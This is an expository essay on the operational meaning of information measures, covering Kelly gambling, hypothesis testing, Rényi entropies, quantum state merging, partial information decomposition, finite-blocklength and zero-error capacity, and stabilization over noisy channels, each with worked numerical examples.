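In *The Bandwagon*, a one-page editorial, Shannon (1956) wrote that information theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments", partly through its connection with fashionable subjects such as computers and automation. Researchers were applying it to biology, psychology and economics. He expected some of this work to succeed, but said that it would take experiments and that borrowing the theory's vocabulary would not be enough. Only tests can establish, for example, whether people sometimes behave like ideal decoders. The theory's measures had become popular well beyond the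 problems that the coding theorems cover, so the theorems cannot fully explain their popularity.

The same thing had happened within engineering. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, observed that only Shannon's theorem gave the transmission rate, H(X) − H(X|Y), its significance. Yet some engineers were designing radar detectors to maximize this rate, even though an enemy aircraft does not encode its position for the radar operator. Kelly wrote that "without further analysis such a procedure is unjustified".

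Maximizing the transmission rate can go wrong even in a simple case. Suppose an aircraft is present half the time. One detector never misses it but raises a false alarm 20 per cent of the time when the sky is empty. Another never raises a false alarm but misses 15 per cent of aircraft. The mutual information between the sky and the detector's output is 0.61 bits for the first and 0.68 for the second, so an engineer who maximizes the rate will choose the second, although an air-defence commander would probably prefer the first because it misses no aircraft.

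With a code, the sender could spread each message over many uses of the second detector's channel and benefit from its higher rate. Without a code, the choice depends on how much worse a missed aircraft is than a false alarm, which the probabilities in Shannon's formula do not include. Kelly accepted that a general answer would have to account for how bad each error is, but he thought that approach was too broad to shed light on communication in particular. He looked instead for a task in which the transmission rate matters even without coding, and found one in gambling.

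## Information measures introduced later, and the theorems that did or did not support them

Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before anyone else hears them. The two teams in each game are equally matched, so bets pay even money. If the wire has no noise, the gambler stakes all his money on every game and doubles it each time. His capital grows at a rate of one bit per bet, if each doubling counts as one bit.

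### Betting over a noisy wire

Suppose the wire is the one-percent channel. Staking everything still gives the highest expected capital, 1.98ᴺ times the starting sum after N games, but the first wrong report ruins him. He has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 games.

Let him stake a fixed fraction f of his capital instead. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series he wins about 99 per cent of his bets, so by the law of large numbers his growth rate per bet tends to

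G = 0.99 log₂(1 + f) + 0.01 log₂(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.99/(1 + f) = 0.01/(1 − f), so the best fraction is f = 0.98. A win then multiplies his capital by 1.98, which is 2 × 0.99, and a loss by 0.02, which is 2 × 0.01. Hence

G = 1 + 0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 1 − 0.081 = 0.919.

The wire carries each result as it happens, sometimes with errors, and the gambler bets on it immediately. In the long run his capital grows by 89 per cent per game, or about 0.92 bits. This rate equals the capacity of the channel, although nobody has used a code. If he staked only half his capital on each game, the rate would be 0.569 bits.

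Kelly extended the result to events with any number of outcomes and unequal probabilities p(x). Fair odds return 1/p(x) for each dollar on outcome x. After receiving the signal y, the gambler divides his whole capital among the outcomes, putting a fraction b(x|y) on each, and his growth rate is

G = Σ p(x, y) log₂(b(x|y)/p(x)).

The best choice is b(x|y) = p(x|y), because relative entropy is never negative, and the rate is then the mutual information, H(X) − H(X|Y). The gambler cannot choose the outcome probabilities, so this rate equals the capacity only if those probabilities maximize the mutual information, as they do for equally matched teams.

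The difference in growth rates stays the same when the odds are not fair, provided the bookmaker takes no cut. Suppose he pays 3 dollars for each dollar bet on the home team and 1.50 for each dollar bet on the away team, though the teams are still equally matched. A gambler without a wire can grow his capital at 0.085 bits per bet and one with the wire at 1.004, a difference of 0.919 as before.

Kelly proved that his gambler eventually gets and stays ahead of anyone who divides his money in other fixed proportions. He left open the comparison with strategies that change over time, which Leo Breiman took up in 1961. The result also depends on reinvestment. In Kelly's counterexample, the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should then bet the whole dollar every time, for an expected profit of 98 cents, and the mutual information no longer matters.

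### Telling two sources apart

Relative entropy, D(p‖q), first came up as the extra length of a code designed for the wrong probabilities. It also has a meaning in statistics. Suppose an inspector sees n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.1 or 0.5, and must decide which. She has to recognize the 0.1 coin at least 95 per cent of the time and, within that limit, wants to mistake a fair coin for it as rarely as possible.

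Let P stand for the 0.1 coin, Q for the fair coin and β for the smallest achievable probability of that mistake. Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein, is that

(1/n) log₂(1/β) → D(P‖Q) as n grows.

Here D(P‖Q) is 0.531, so the probability of the mistake shrinks roughly as 2^(−0.531n).

The proof again uses typical sequences. The inspector divides the observed sequence's probability under P by its probability under Q. Each head adds log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.322, to the logarithm of this ratio, and each tail adds log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.848. If the coin is P, the average contribution per toss is 0.531, so nearly every long sequence it produces is about 2^(0.531n) times as probable under P as under Q. The inspector answers "P" for exactly those sequences. Their total probability under P is at most 1, so their total probability under Q is at most about 2^(−0.531n).

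The converse covers any other test that recognizes P 95 per cent of the time. The sequences it assigns to P must include typical ones whose total probability under P is nearly 95 per cent, and the fair coin produces those with a probability of roughly 2^(−0.531n) too. Changing 95 per cent to 50 or 99 does not change the exponent in the limit, just as in Shannon's Theorem 4. With the 95 per cent standard, the exponent approaches its limit slowly, from about 0.42 with 100 tosses to about 0.52 with 10,000.

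The lemma also explains an awkward property of relative entropy, that swapping P and Q changes its value. If the inspector must recognize the fair coin and avoid mistaking the 0.1 coin for it, the exponent is D(Q‖P), or 0.737. If she wants both mistakes to become rare at the same rate, the best exponent is the Chernoff information, which is only 0.162.

Dupuis and colleagues define relative entropy directly from a hypothesis test. For any number of observations, it is the logarithm of one over the error probability of the best test, apart from a scaling factor. The usual formula follows in the limit as the number of observations grows.

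### Tasks for the Rényi entropies

Rényi introduced his entropies from axioms, but Csiszár reports in *Stochastics* that Rényi thought a quantity deserved to be called an information measure only if it helped to solve concrete problems. Rényi soon found such a problem himself, in a version of twenty questions in which the questions are random.

Suppose there are a million objects, and each question assigns every object the answer "yes" with probability 0.1 and "no" with probability 0.9, independently. Singling out one particular object then takes about 43 questions. After k questions, the object's list of answers typically has a probability of about 2^(−0.469k), where 0.469 bits is the Shannon entropy of one answer. The list is therefore unlikely to match any other object's once 0.469k exceeds log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9.

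Suppose the questions stay the same, but success now means that no two of the objects share a list of answers. Two objects get the same answer to a question with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, which is 2^(−0.286), and 0.286 is the Rényi entropy of order 2. There are about n²/2 pairs among n objects, so the number of questions has to be about 2 × 19.9/0.286, or 139.

L. L. Campbell published a coding theorem for the Rényi entropies in 1965. Campbell (1966), in *Definition of Entropy by Means of a Coding Problem*, objected that the axioms for these entropies had little apparent connection with coding, and gave a short proof of the link. Shannon's theorem is about the average codeword length. In some systems, such as a transmitter with a small buffer, one very long codeword does more harm than several slightly long ones, so let a codeword of length ℓ cost 2^(tℓ) for some t above zero. Converting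 the average cost back into a length gives

L(t) = (1/t) log₂ Σ p(x) 2^(tℓ(x)).

Campbell proved that L(t) cannot be less than the Rényi entropy of order α = 1/(1 + t). The case t = 1, in which each extra digit doubles the cost, takes one line. For any prefix code,

(Σ √p)² = (Σ √(p 2^ℓ) √(2^(−ℓ)))² ≤ (Σ p 2^ℓ)(Σ 2^(−ℓ)) ≤ Σ p 2^ℓ.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second follows from the Kraft inequality. Taking logarithms gives L(1) ≥ 2 log₂ Σ √p, where the right side is the Rényi entropy of order 1/2. For other values of t, Campbell used Hölder's inequality instead.

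For the four-letter source, the limit is 2 log₂(0.707 + 0.5 + 0.354 + 0.354), or about 1.87, compared with a Shannon entropy of 1.75. Shannon's code has lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the average of 2^length is 4 and L(1) = 2. Giving every letter a two-digit label does equally well. The ideal lengths are about 1.44, 1.94, 2.44 and 2.44, which are closer together because the penalty makes long codewords worth shortening. Rounding lengths up adds less than one digit to L(1). Coding in long blocks spreads that addition over many letters, so L(1) per letter can be brought arbitrarily close to 1.87.

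As t shrinks to zero, the penalty becomes proportional to length and the limit returns to 1.75 bits. As t grows, only the longest codeword matters, and the limit rises to the Hartley entropy of 2 bits.

Campbell's 1966 paper also derives the Rényi entropies from requirements on codes. Campbell allowed any continuous cost that rises with length, and required that average lengths add when codewords for independent messages are joined. Only linear and exponential costs qualify. If equally likely messages should also get equally long codewords, the lowest attainable average length must be Shannon's entropy or one of Rényi's. These requirements are axioms too, but because they are about codes, one can check them against what a user of codes wants.

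Csiszár lists four areas in which the Rényi entropies have operational meanings, namely random search, codes with an exponential penalty on length, block coding and privacy amplification. In block coding, they give "cutoff rates" that bound how fast the error probability falls as the rate moves away from its limit. In privacy amplification, a cryptographic procedure, two people share a string that an eavesdropper partly knows and shorten it to a key about which she knows almost nothing. They can use the order-2 entropy of the string, given what she knows, to work out how long the key can safely be.

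The min-entropy applied to the thief with only one guess at a password. Erdal Arıkan considered a thief who can keep guessing, starting with the most likely password and working down. For passwords of n letters from the four-letter source, the average number of guesses grows roughly as 2^(1.87n), so the order-1/2 entropy applies here too.

### Formulas in search of a task

Fewer theorems support the Havrda–Charvát entropies than the Rényi entropies. Csiszár names one task for which a member of the family is the natural measure. In this task, a receiver wants to know only whether the letter sent is the one she has in mind. She compares the incoming digits with the codeword for her letter and stops at the first difference, or at the end. The problem is to find the average number of digits she checks when her letter and the sender's are drawn independently from the four-letter source.

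With Shannon's code, she always checks the first digit. She checks the second only if neither letter is A, which has probability 1/4, and the third only if both are C or D, which has probability 1/16. She therefore checks 1.3125 digits on average, which equals the Havrda–Charvát entropy of degree 2 in the form 2(1 − Σ p²). Rudolf Ahlswede proved that no prefix code can have an average lower than this entropy.

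For most other degrees there is no comparable result. Each Havrda–Charvát entropy can be converted to the Rényi entropy with the same α by a fixed function, but Campbell's theorem then applies to the Rényi entropy, not to the Havrda–Charvát entropy itself. For the four-letter source and α = 1/2, the Havrda–Charvát entropy is 2.21 when scaled so that a fair coin has entropy 1. This cannot be the limit for a code, because two binary digits per letter are enough for any penalty on length.

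*Information theoretical properties of Tsallis entropies* (2004) proves chain rules for these entropies, which physicists call Tsallis entropies, but leaves open what coding problem they might answer and what exactly the parameter means. *Information-theoretic structure for the Tsallis q-entropy in statistical physics* (2026) adds a version of the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, which extends Shannon's result on the probabilities of long sequences to sources with memory. The original theorem is a step towards a source-coding theorem, but the generalized version would still need an argument about codes to establish a limit on what any code can achieve.

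János Aczél, who had helped to find the most appealing axioms for Shannon's entropy, observed in *Measuring information beyond communication theory* (1984) that new entropies were appearing almost daily and that most would probably be "completely useless". He thought the ideal measure starts from an applied problem, turns out to have interesting properties, and only then gets a theorem showing that those properties single it out. Many authors instead added parameters to a known formula, worked out the properties of the result, and presented those properties as axioms.

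Aczél allowed that three two-parameter families might prove useful, because they were natural generalizations or included the Rényi and Havrda–Charvát entropies as special cases. This is a weaker reason than Rényi had asked for, since it does not depend on the new families solving any problem.

The tasks described so far give the four-letter source six different scores.

| Task | Measure | Value |
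| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimize the longest codeword | Hartley entropy | 2 |
| Minimize average cost, when each extra digit doubles it | Rényi entropy, order 1/2 | 1.87 |
| Minimize average length | Shannon entropy | 1.75 |
| Tell all objects apart by random labels | Rényi entropy, order 2 | 1.54 |
| Check whether two letters match | Havrda–Charvát entropy, degree 2 | 1.31 |
| Guess the letter in one attempt | Min-entropy | 1 |

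None of these values is a correction of the others. A designer who uses 1.87 for average length will wrongly conclude that a good code is impossible, and one who uses 1.75 for exponential cost will look for a code that does not exist.

Dupuis and colleagues point out that many tasks share the same information measures, although one would expect each task to have its own. Two closely related families, the smooth min- and max-entropies, cover many tasks, including extracting random bits, compressing data and sending messages over a channel. They also converge to Shannon's entropy over many independent repetitions. This helps explain why Shannon's formula turns up so often.

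### Quantum sources and negative entropy

John von Neumann introduced the quantum entropy formula for physical systems in the 1920s, before anyone knew of a compression task for it. Benjamin Schumacher found one in the 1990s and coined the word "qubit" for a quantum system with two perfectly distinguishable states.

If a source emits particles whose spin points either up or sideways, with equal probability, the Shannon entropy of the choice is one bit. But the two states overlap, so no measurement can reliably tell them apart, and a receiver who wants only the particles' states needs less than one qubit for each. The average of the two states' density matrices has eigenvalues 0.854 and 0.146. Von Neumann's entropy is Shannon's formula applied to these eigenvalues, which gives 0.601.

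*Quantum Information Theory* states both halves of Schumacher's theorem in terms of fidelity, which is the probability that the decoded state passes a test for being the original one. If the code uses slightly more qubits per signal than the entropy, the fidelity can be made arbitrarily close to 1 for long enough strings. If it uses slightly fewer, the fidelity falls towards zero as the strings get longer. The encoder keeps the small part of the state space in which long strings almost entirely lie, much as Shannon's code numbers only the typical sequences. In *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016), a code compresses just three spins into two qubits with a fidelity of 0.923, compared with 0.854 for sending two spins untouched and guessing the third.

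The theorem covers only pure signal states, which contain no randomness of their own, as *Quantum Coding Theorem for Mixed States* points out. A source that always emits the same completely random qubit has a von Neumann entropy of 1, but nothing needs to be sent, because the receiver can prepare such qubits herself.

Conditional entropy was harder to interpret because in quantum theory it can be negative. It is defined as H(A|B) = H(AB) − H(B), as it is for ordinary random variables. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one particle of a Bell pair, two qubits in a maximally entangled state. The pair's state is completely definite, so H(AB) = 0, while Bob's particle alone looks completely random, so H(B) = 1. Hence H(A|B) = −1, which is hard to interpret as Bob's uncertainty about Alice's particle.

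Horodecki, Oppenheim and Winter (2005), in *Quantum information can be negative*, answered this with a task called state merging. Alice and Bob hold many copies of a shared state, and Alice has to transfer her part to Bob, who can use what he already has. They may send unlimited ordinary messages, but any entanglement they use up is counted. *Quantum state merging and negative information* (2005) proved in full that the least entanglement they need is H(A|B) Bell pairs per copy.

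If Alice's particle is maximally entangled with a third system and Bob has nothing, they need one Bell pair, which they use to teleport the particle. If they instead share the Bell pair from the puzzle, Bob can prepare a fresh pair in his own laboratory. He then has the complete state, and the original pair is left over for later teleportation, so the value of −1 means a gain of one pair. *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) adds that the ordinary messages also have a minimum rate, the mutual information between Alice's part and the third system, and that one protocol can achieve both minimums at once.

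In 2010 Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio published a generalized quantum version of Stein's lemma, which gave a measure called the regularized relative entropy of entanglement its operational meaning. The lemma concerns how fast the error can fall, as the number of copies grows, when telling an entangled state from every unentangled state. In 2023 Mario Berta and colleagues, including Brandão and Plenio, reported a gap in the proof. That left the measure's operational meaning unproven until *A solution of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma* (2024) and *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma and Second Law of Quantum Resource Theories* (2024) closed the gap.

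A formula can also be easier to generalize than the coding theorem that supports it. Short and Wehner (2009), in *Entropy in general physical theories*, defined an entropy for any theory with finite systems, states and measurements, including hypothetical theories with stronger correlations than quantum theory allows. This entropy reduces to Shannon's in classical theory and von Neumann's in quantum theory. But to prove a coding theorem, they had to define the size of a system and specify which encodings the theory permits, and they needed further assumptions that only some theories satisfy.

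### What two variables have in common

If X is a fair binary digit sent over the one-percent channel and Y is the output, three theorems give three different values for how much X and Y have in common.

The mutual information, 0.919 bits, is the saving from compressing the two sequences together instead of separately. Aaron Wyner's common information applies when one person compresses both sequences for two receivers, one of whom wants X and the other Y. She sends one shared file to both and a private file to each, and the three files together must be no longer than the joint entropy. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) explains that Wyner's quantity is the lowest possible rate of the shared file, which here is 0.9896 bits. Peter Gács and János Körner's common information measures what two people could each work out, one from X and the other from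 Y, and be sure to agree on. For this channel it is zero, because there is nothing they could be sure to agree on.

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, aims to split the information that two or more sources give about a target. With two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target T, redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergy only from both together. If X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coins and T records whether they match, neither coin alone gives any information about T, but together they determine it, so all the information is synergy. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use the method to study how several signals combine.

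Shannon's quantities do not determine the split:

- I(X₁;T) = redundancy + unique to X₁
- I(X₂;T) = redundancy + unique to X₂
- I(X₁,X₂;T) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

There are three equations for four unknowns, so one of the unknowns needs a separate definition. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. The standard disputed example is two independent fair coins and a target that records both. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, compare several proposals, including Williams and Beer's original, a later one based on the possibilities that both sources exclude, and BROJA, by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues. The redundancy, in bits, that each proposal assigns to the coins determines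 the other parts.

| Proposal | Redundancy | Unique to each coin | Synergy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williams and Beer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to the correct total of two bits.

Adding axioms has not settled the matter. Matthias and colleagues proved that no decomposition can have all three of these properties of mutual information: it is never negative, it obeys a chain rule for targets with two parts, and it does not change when the outcomes are relabelled. In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) found a deeper problem for three or more sources. They constructed two systems that match in the value of every part but differ in total mutual information, so no rule can recover the total from the parts. They attribute the problem to the standard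 way of labelling the parts and argue that better axioms will not fix it.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*, attribute the disagreement to the lack of a clear task and propose one from data privacy. Someone who knows all the sources wants to publish as much as possible about the target without revealing anything about any single source. The synergy is the most she can publish. This task gives synergy a practical interpretation, but the paper still measures the published amount by mutual information, without a separate coding theorem.

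Tian and Shamai (2025), in *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain*, come closer to a coding theorem, for the BROJA measure. They consider a sender with input T and a separate message for each of two receivers, one of whom sees X₁ and the other X₂. If the receivers work alone, their chances of decoding correctly depend only on how each output relates to T, so their total rate cannot exceed the smallest mutual information between T and the pair (X₁, X₂) among all channels that preserve those two relations. BROJA synergy is the gap between this bound and the rate the receivers could reach by pooling what they see, with the sender's input probabilities held fixed. It equals the gain from cooperation when the variables are jointly Gaussian. In general it is only a lower bound on that gain, because the exact capacity of some broadcast channels is unknown.

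These two interpretations give different values for the synergy of the two coins. The receivers gain nothing by cooperating, because each already gets one bit and the coins contain only two bits in total, so the synergy is zero. In the privacy task the synergy is one bit, because announcing whether the coins match reveals information about the pair but none about either coin alone.

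## When capacity is the wrong limit: short messages, zero error, control and quantum channels

Capacity is the right limit for a sender who can use blocks of any length, accepts a tiny chance of failure, and has a channel whose noise averages out over a long block. Changing one of these conditions can change the limit, sometimes by a small correction and sometimes so much that its formula no longer contains mutual information.

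### Blocks of fixed length

A factory robot that needs a stop command cannot wait 100 seconds for a long block to arrive. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory*, list industrial automation and self-driving cars among the uses that need both short delays and high reliability. They expect 6G networks to cut delays from milliseconds to microseconds and raise reliability from 99.999 to 99.9999 per cent.

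Suppose a sender on the one-percent channel uses blocks of 1,000 digits and can accept one failed block in 1,000. The noise flips ten digits on average, but it flips more than 20 in about 0.15 per cent of blocks and more than 21 in about 0.065 per cent. To fail only once in 1,000 blocks, a code has to correct the equivalent of every pattern of up to 20 errors and more than half of the patterns of 21. That is about 2^143 patterns for each codeword, so the 2^1000 possible received strings have room for at most about 2^857 codewords. An estimate based on capacity would be 2^919, because it counts only the 2^81 or so error patterns of a typical block.

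Random codes come close to this bound. *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime* (Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú, 2010) derives bounds on the average error of random codes that are tight enough for short blocks. One of them shows that a code with 2^855 codewords exists here. The best rate is therefore about 0.86, below the capacity of 0.919.

The same paper shows that a short formula gives nearly the same answer:

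R ≈ C − √(V/n) × Q⁻¹(ε).

Here n is the block length and ε is the accepted error probability. A normally distributed quantity has probability ε of being more than Q⁻¹(ε) standard deviations above its mean. For one failure in 1,000, Q⁻¹(ε) is 3.09.

V is the channel's dispersion, which measures how much its noise varies. When input x produces output y, the information density is log₂(p(y|x)/p(y)), and mutual information is its average. On the one-percent channel with 0 and 1 equally likely, a correct digit has an information density of log₂(0.99/0.5), or 0.986, and a flipped digit has log₂(0.01/0.5), or −5.644. The average is 0.919, which is C, and the variance is 0.435, which is V. The formula gives

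R ≈ 0.919 − √(0.435/1000) × 3.09 = 0.919 − 0.064 = 0.855.

*A simpler derivation of the coding theorem* (2012) explains where the correction comes from. Let i be the total information density of a block. In a random code of rate R, the chance that some wrong codeword scores at least as high as the right one is at most 2^(nR − i), so failure is likely only when i/n falls below R. Shannon needed only the law of large numbers, which implies that i/n approaches C. By the central limit theorem, i/n is also roughly normal, with standard deviation √(V/n), so a sender who wants error probability ε has to set the rate Q⁻¹(ε) standard deviations below C.

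Volker Strassen had found this correction in the early 1960s for memoryless channels with a finite number of symbols. It supplies the constant in Wolfowitz's K√n term. Polyanskiy and colleagues extended it to radio channels and showed that it is accurate for blocks as short as 100 symbols. For the one-percent channel, it gives these rates:

| Digits per block | One failure in 10 | One in 1,000 | One in 1,000,000 |
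| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.892 | 0.855 | 0.820 |
| 10,000 | 0.911 | 0.899 | 0.888 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.918 | 0.917 | 0.916 |

Every column tends to 0.919, as the strong converse requires, but at 1,000 digits the rate still depends a good deal on the reliability required. In compression the same correction is added instead of subtracted, which is why the rate for 1,000 tosses of the 0.1 coin varied with the share of the probability to be covered.

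Capacity can even rank two channels in the wrong order. A channel that erases each digit with probability 0.1 and shows the receiver which digits are missing has a capacity of 0.9, lower than that of the one-percent channel, but a dispersion of only 0.09. With blocks of 1,000 digits and one failure in 1,000, it supports a rate of about 0.871, a higher rate than the one-percent channel. The one-percent channel overtakes it only when the blocks are longer than about 3,300 digits.

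Separate codes for compression and error protection also lose some performance at these lengths, since each needs its own safety margin.

Both kinds of proof still work for short blocks, but their bounds no longer coincide. Polyanskiy and colleagues note that there is no exact formula for the best rate at a given length and error probability. This hardly matters to an engineer, because the two bounds above differ by only two message bits in 855. Mutual information is still the first term of the approximation, but a single number is no longer enough to describe the channel.

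### No errors at all

The strong converse applies to every allowed error probability strictly between 0 and 1. In 1956 Shannon studied the case of exactly zero error, where the receiver must never confuse two messages.

His best-known example has five inputs, numbered 0 to 4 and arranged in a circle. Each input produces either its own number or the next one round the circle, so 4 produces 4 or 0. A receiver who sees 1 cannot tell whether the sender used 0 or 1. If the two outputs are equally likely, the noise has an entropy of one bit, and the ordinary capacity is log₂ 5 − 1, or 1.322 bits per use.

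With a single use and no errors allowed, the sender can choose between 0 and 2, which never produce the same output. Any three inputs include two neighbours, so the limit for one use is one bit. Repeating this code gives four messages in two uses, but there is a code with five:

00, 12, 24, 31, 43.

Any two of these words have, in at least one position, digits that are not neighbours on the circle. For example, 00 and 12 have neighbouring first digits, but their second digits, 0 and 2, are not neighbours. Sending one of five messages in two uses gives a rate of ½ log₂ 5, or about 1.161 bits per use.

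Longer blocks could not raise the rate above 1.322, because a code that never fails also meets the ordinary standard of reliability. Whether they could raise it above 1.161 was unknown until 1979, when László Lovász proved that 1.161 is the limit.

His proof uses an umbrella with five ribs of length 1, one for each input, arranged around the handle in the same order as the inputs on the circle. The umbrella opens until any two non-neighbouring ribs are at right angles. The square of each rib's component along the handle is then 1/√5.

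Each word of n digits is assigned the tensor product of its digits' ribs, a vector whose coordinates are all the products formed by taking one coordinate from each rib. The dot product of two word vectors is the product of the dot products of their ribs at each position. If the receiver can never confuse two words, then in some position their digits are different and not neighbours, so one of the factors is zero and the two vectors are at right angles. The tensor product of n copies of the handle has length 1, and the square of each word vector's component along it is (1/√5)ⁿ.

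By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared components of a unit vector along mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. A code with M words therefore satisfies M × (1/√5)ⁿ ≤ 1, so M is at most 5^(n/2) and the rate is at most ½ log₂ 5. The five-word code achieves exactly this rate. Lean's *Shannon capacity of the pentagon* lists machine-checked proofs of this result that several AI systems produced in June and July 2026.

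The zero-error capacity is still unknown for a circle of seven inputs, or of any larger odd number. Tandon (2026) reviews the progress on seven in *Strengthening Recursive Constructions for Zero-Error Shannon Capacity*. One use of the channel allows three messages, two uses allow ten, and three allow 33. In 2019 Sven Polak and Alexander Schrijver found a code of 367 five-digit words. Using that code twice gives 134,689 ten-digit words, and in July 2026 *Improved lower bounds for the Shannon capacity of odd cycles* (2026) reported a code of 134,753, found with ChatGPT. Others then turned the improvement into a method for building longer codes, and in August Tandon reached 1.704 bits per use with 500-digit words. By then, the work of 2026 had raised the lower limit by less than 0.0005 bits. Lovász's method gives an upper limit of 1.730.

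Zero-error capacity is easy to calculate for circles with an even number of inputs, because the sender can use every second input and no more elaborate code does better. But Sason (2025) calls the calculation "notoriously difficult" in general, and the answer is known only for some families of channels.

No formula based on mutual information could give the zero-error capacity, because it depends only on which errors are possible, not on how likely they are. If the five-input channel produces the next number only once in a million uses, its ordinary capacity rises to almost log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, but its zero-error capacity is still 1.161 bits. The zero-error capacity of the one-percent channel is zero because the noise can turn any string into any other. The Hartley entropy behaves similarly in compression, where every possible outcome needs a codeword, however unlikely it is.

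Only the operational definition remains from Shannon's original justification. Capacity is still defined as the best rate over all codes. For five inputs, matching upper and lower bounds prove its value, but for seven inputs there is no known formula for calculating it.

### Keeping an unstable system under control

Some receivers act on the data rather than store it. For example, a balancing machine's deviation from upright might double at every step unless a remote controller corrects it. A sensor measures the deviation and sends the controller R bits per step over a noiseless line.

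Let L be the width of the interval in which, as far as the controller knows, the deviation lies. A message of R bits can divide the interval into 2^R equal parts and say which is correct. The deviation then doubles, and outside disturbances add up to W to the width, so

next width = 2L/2^R + W.

With two bits per step, this is L/2 + W, and the width settles at 2W. With one bit, it is L + W, so the width grows without bound.

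The converse holds even without disturbances. Over t steps, the starting interval stretches to 2ᵗL. The controller can receive at most 2^(Rt) different sequences of messages, and each leads to one sequence of corrections, which shifts the possible positions without bringing them closer together. For at least one sequence of messages, the possible positions therefore still span at least 2^((1−R)t) × L, which grows without limit if R is below one. More generally, if deviations grow by a factor of a at each step, the controller needs more than log₂ a bits per step when there are disturbances and at least log₂ a when there are none, a result known as the data-rate theorem.

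*The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that a noisy channel may not be good enough for stabilization even when its capacity is above log₂ a. As an extreme case, suppose a channel delivers a real number with perfect precision 70 per cent of the time and loses it otherwise. A real number can hold any number of bits, so the channel's capacity is infinite.

Now let the sensor send the exact deviation at each step. If the number arrives, the controller cancels the deviation completely and only the newest disturbance remains. If it is lost, the deviation doubles and its square quadruples. The disturbances are independent and have a mean square of 1, so

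next mean square = 0.3 × 4 × (current mean square) + 1.

The multiplier is 1.2, so the mean squared deviation grows without limit. Starting from zero, it exceeds 45,000 after 50 steps. A better code would not help, because the controller receives no information about new disturbances during a run of losses, and no code can describe a disturbance before it happens. A run of k losses has probability 0.3ᵏ and multiplies the squared deviation by 4ᵏ, so as k increases, the squared deviation grows faster than the probability falls.

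If the channel lost only 20 per cent of the numbers, the multiplier would be 0.8 and the mean square would settle at 5. Both channels have infinite capacity, so capacity cannot be used to distinguish the usable one from the unusable one.

Whether the machine is stable also depends on how the deviation is measured. At 30 per cent losses, the multiplier for the average size of the deviation, without squaring, is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, so this average stays bounded even though the average squared deviation does not.

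Sahai and Mitter replace capacity with anytime capacity, which has a reliability parameter α. It is the highest rate at which the sender can keep supplying new bits while the receiver's chance of still being wrong about a bit d steps old falls at least as fast as 2^(−αd), for every delay d. If deviations double at each step, keeping their mean square bounded requires an anytime capacity above one bit per step at a reliability slightly above α = 2, where the chance of error falls by more than a factor of four per step. On the channel that loses 30 per cent of its numbers, the chance that nothing has arrived for d steps is 0.3ᵈ, which falls too slowly.

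Ordinary block codes work poorly for this task because the receiver never corrects a wrongly decoded block, and in a control loop the resulting error doubles at every later step. An anytime code lets the receiver keep revising its estimates of old bits, so serious errors do not last.

Sahai and Mitter proved that a system can be stabilized over a channel only if the channel has enough anytime capacity. This condition is also sufficient if the sensor knows enough about what the controller has received. If a system has several unstable parts that grow at different speeds, each part needs its own rate and reliability. Part II of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore describes a channel by the region of rate and reliability combinations it can support.

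This is still an operational theorem with two halves, but it relates one task to another. A channel can stabilize the machine if it can carry bits with a certain kind of reliability, and anytime capacity is itself defined by what codes can do. The theorem does not give a formula that can be computed from the channel's probabilities, as the formula for C can. The logarithm of the growth factor is still the rate the controller needs, and on a noiseless line that rate is enough.

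### Noise that does not average out

The formula for C also requires the information density of a long block to settle near its average. Suppose a new line is the one-percent channel with probability 0.8 and otherwise flips one digit in ten. Its quality never changes, and neither the sender nor the receiver knows in advance which line they have.

The mutual information is 0.8 × 0.919 + 0.2 × 0.531, or about 0.84 bits per digit in a long block. No code can use that rate reliably, because a fifth of new lines are the worse kind, with a capacity of 0.531, and long blocks sent over them at 0.84 almost always fail. The highest rate at which errors can become arbitrarily rare is 0.531. A sender who accepts failure on a quarter of new lines can use rates up to 0.919, so the strong converse fails too. The compression rate of the mixed source, in which someone picks one of two coins and keeps tossing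 it, had the same kind of step as the allowed failure probability grew.

Sergio Verdú and Te Sun Han published a formula for the capacity of such channels in 1994. Let i be the information density of a block of n symbols, as before. Each way of choosing the inputs has a largest number r for which the probability that i/n is below r tends to zero as n grows. The capacity is the largest such r over all ways of choosing the inputs, including those that depend on the block length.

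On the new line, i/n settles near 0.919 with probability 0.8 and near 0.531 with probability 0.2, so r is 0.531. On a memoryless channel with a finite number of symbols, i/n always settles near the mutual information, and the formula gives C again.

Polyanskiy and colleagues set out the bounds behind both halves of the proof. For codes with 2^(nR) messages and any γ above zero:

- Achievability: some code has an error probability of at most Pr(i/n ≤ R + γ) + 2^(−nγ).
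- Converse: every code has an error probability of at least Pr(i/n ≤ R − γ) − 2^(−nγ).

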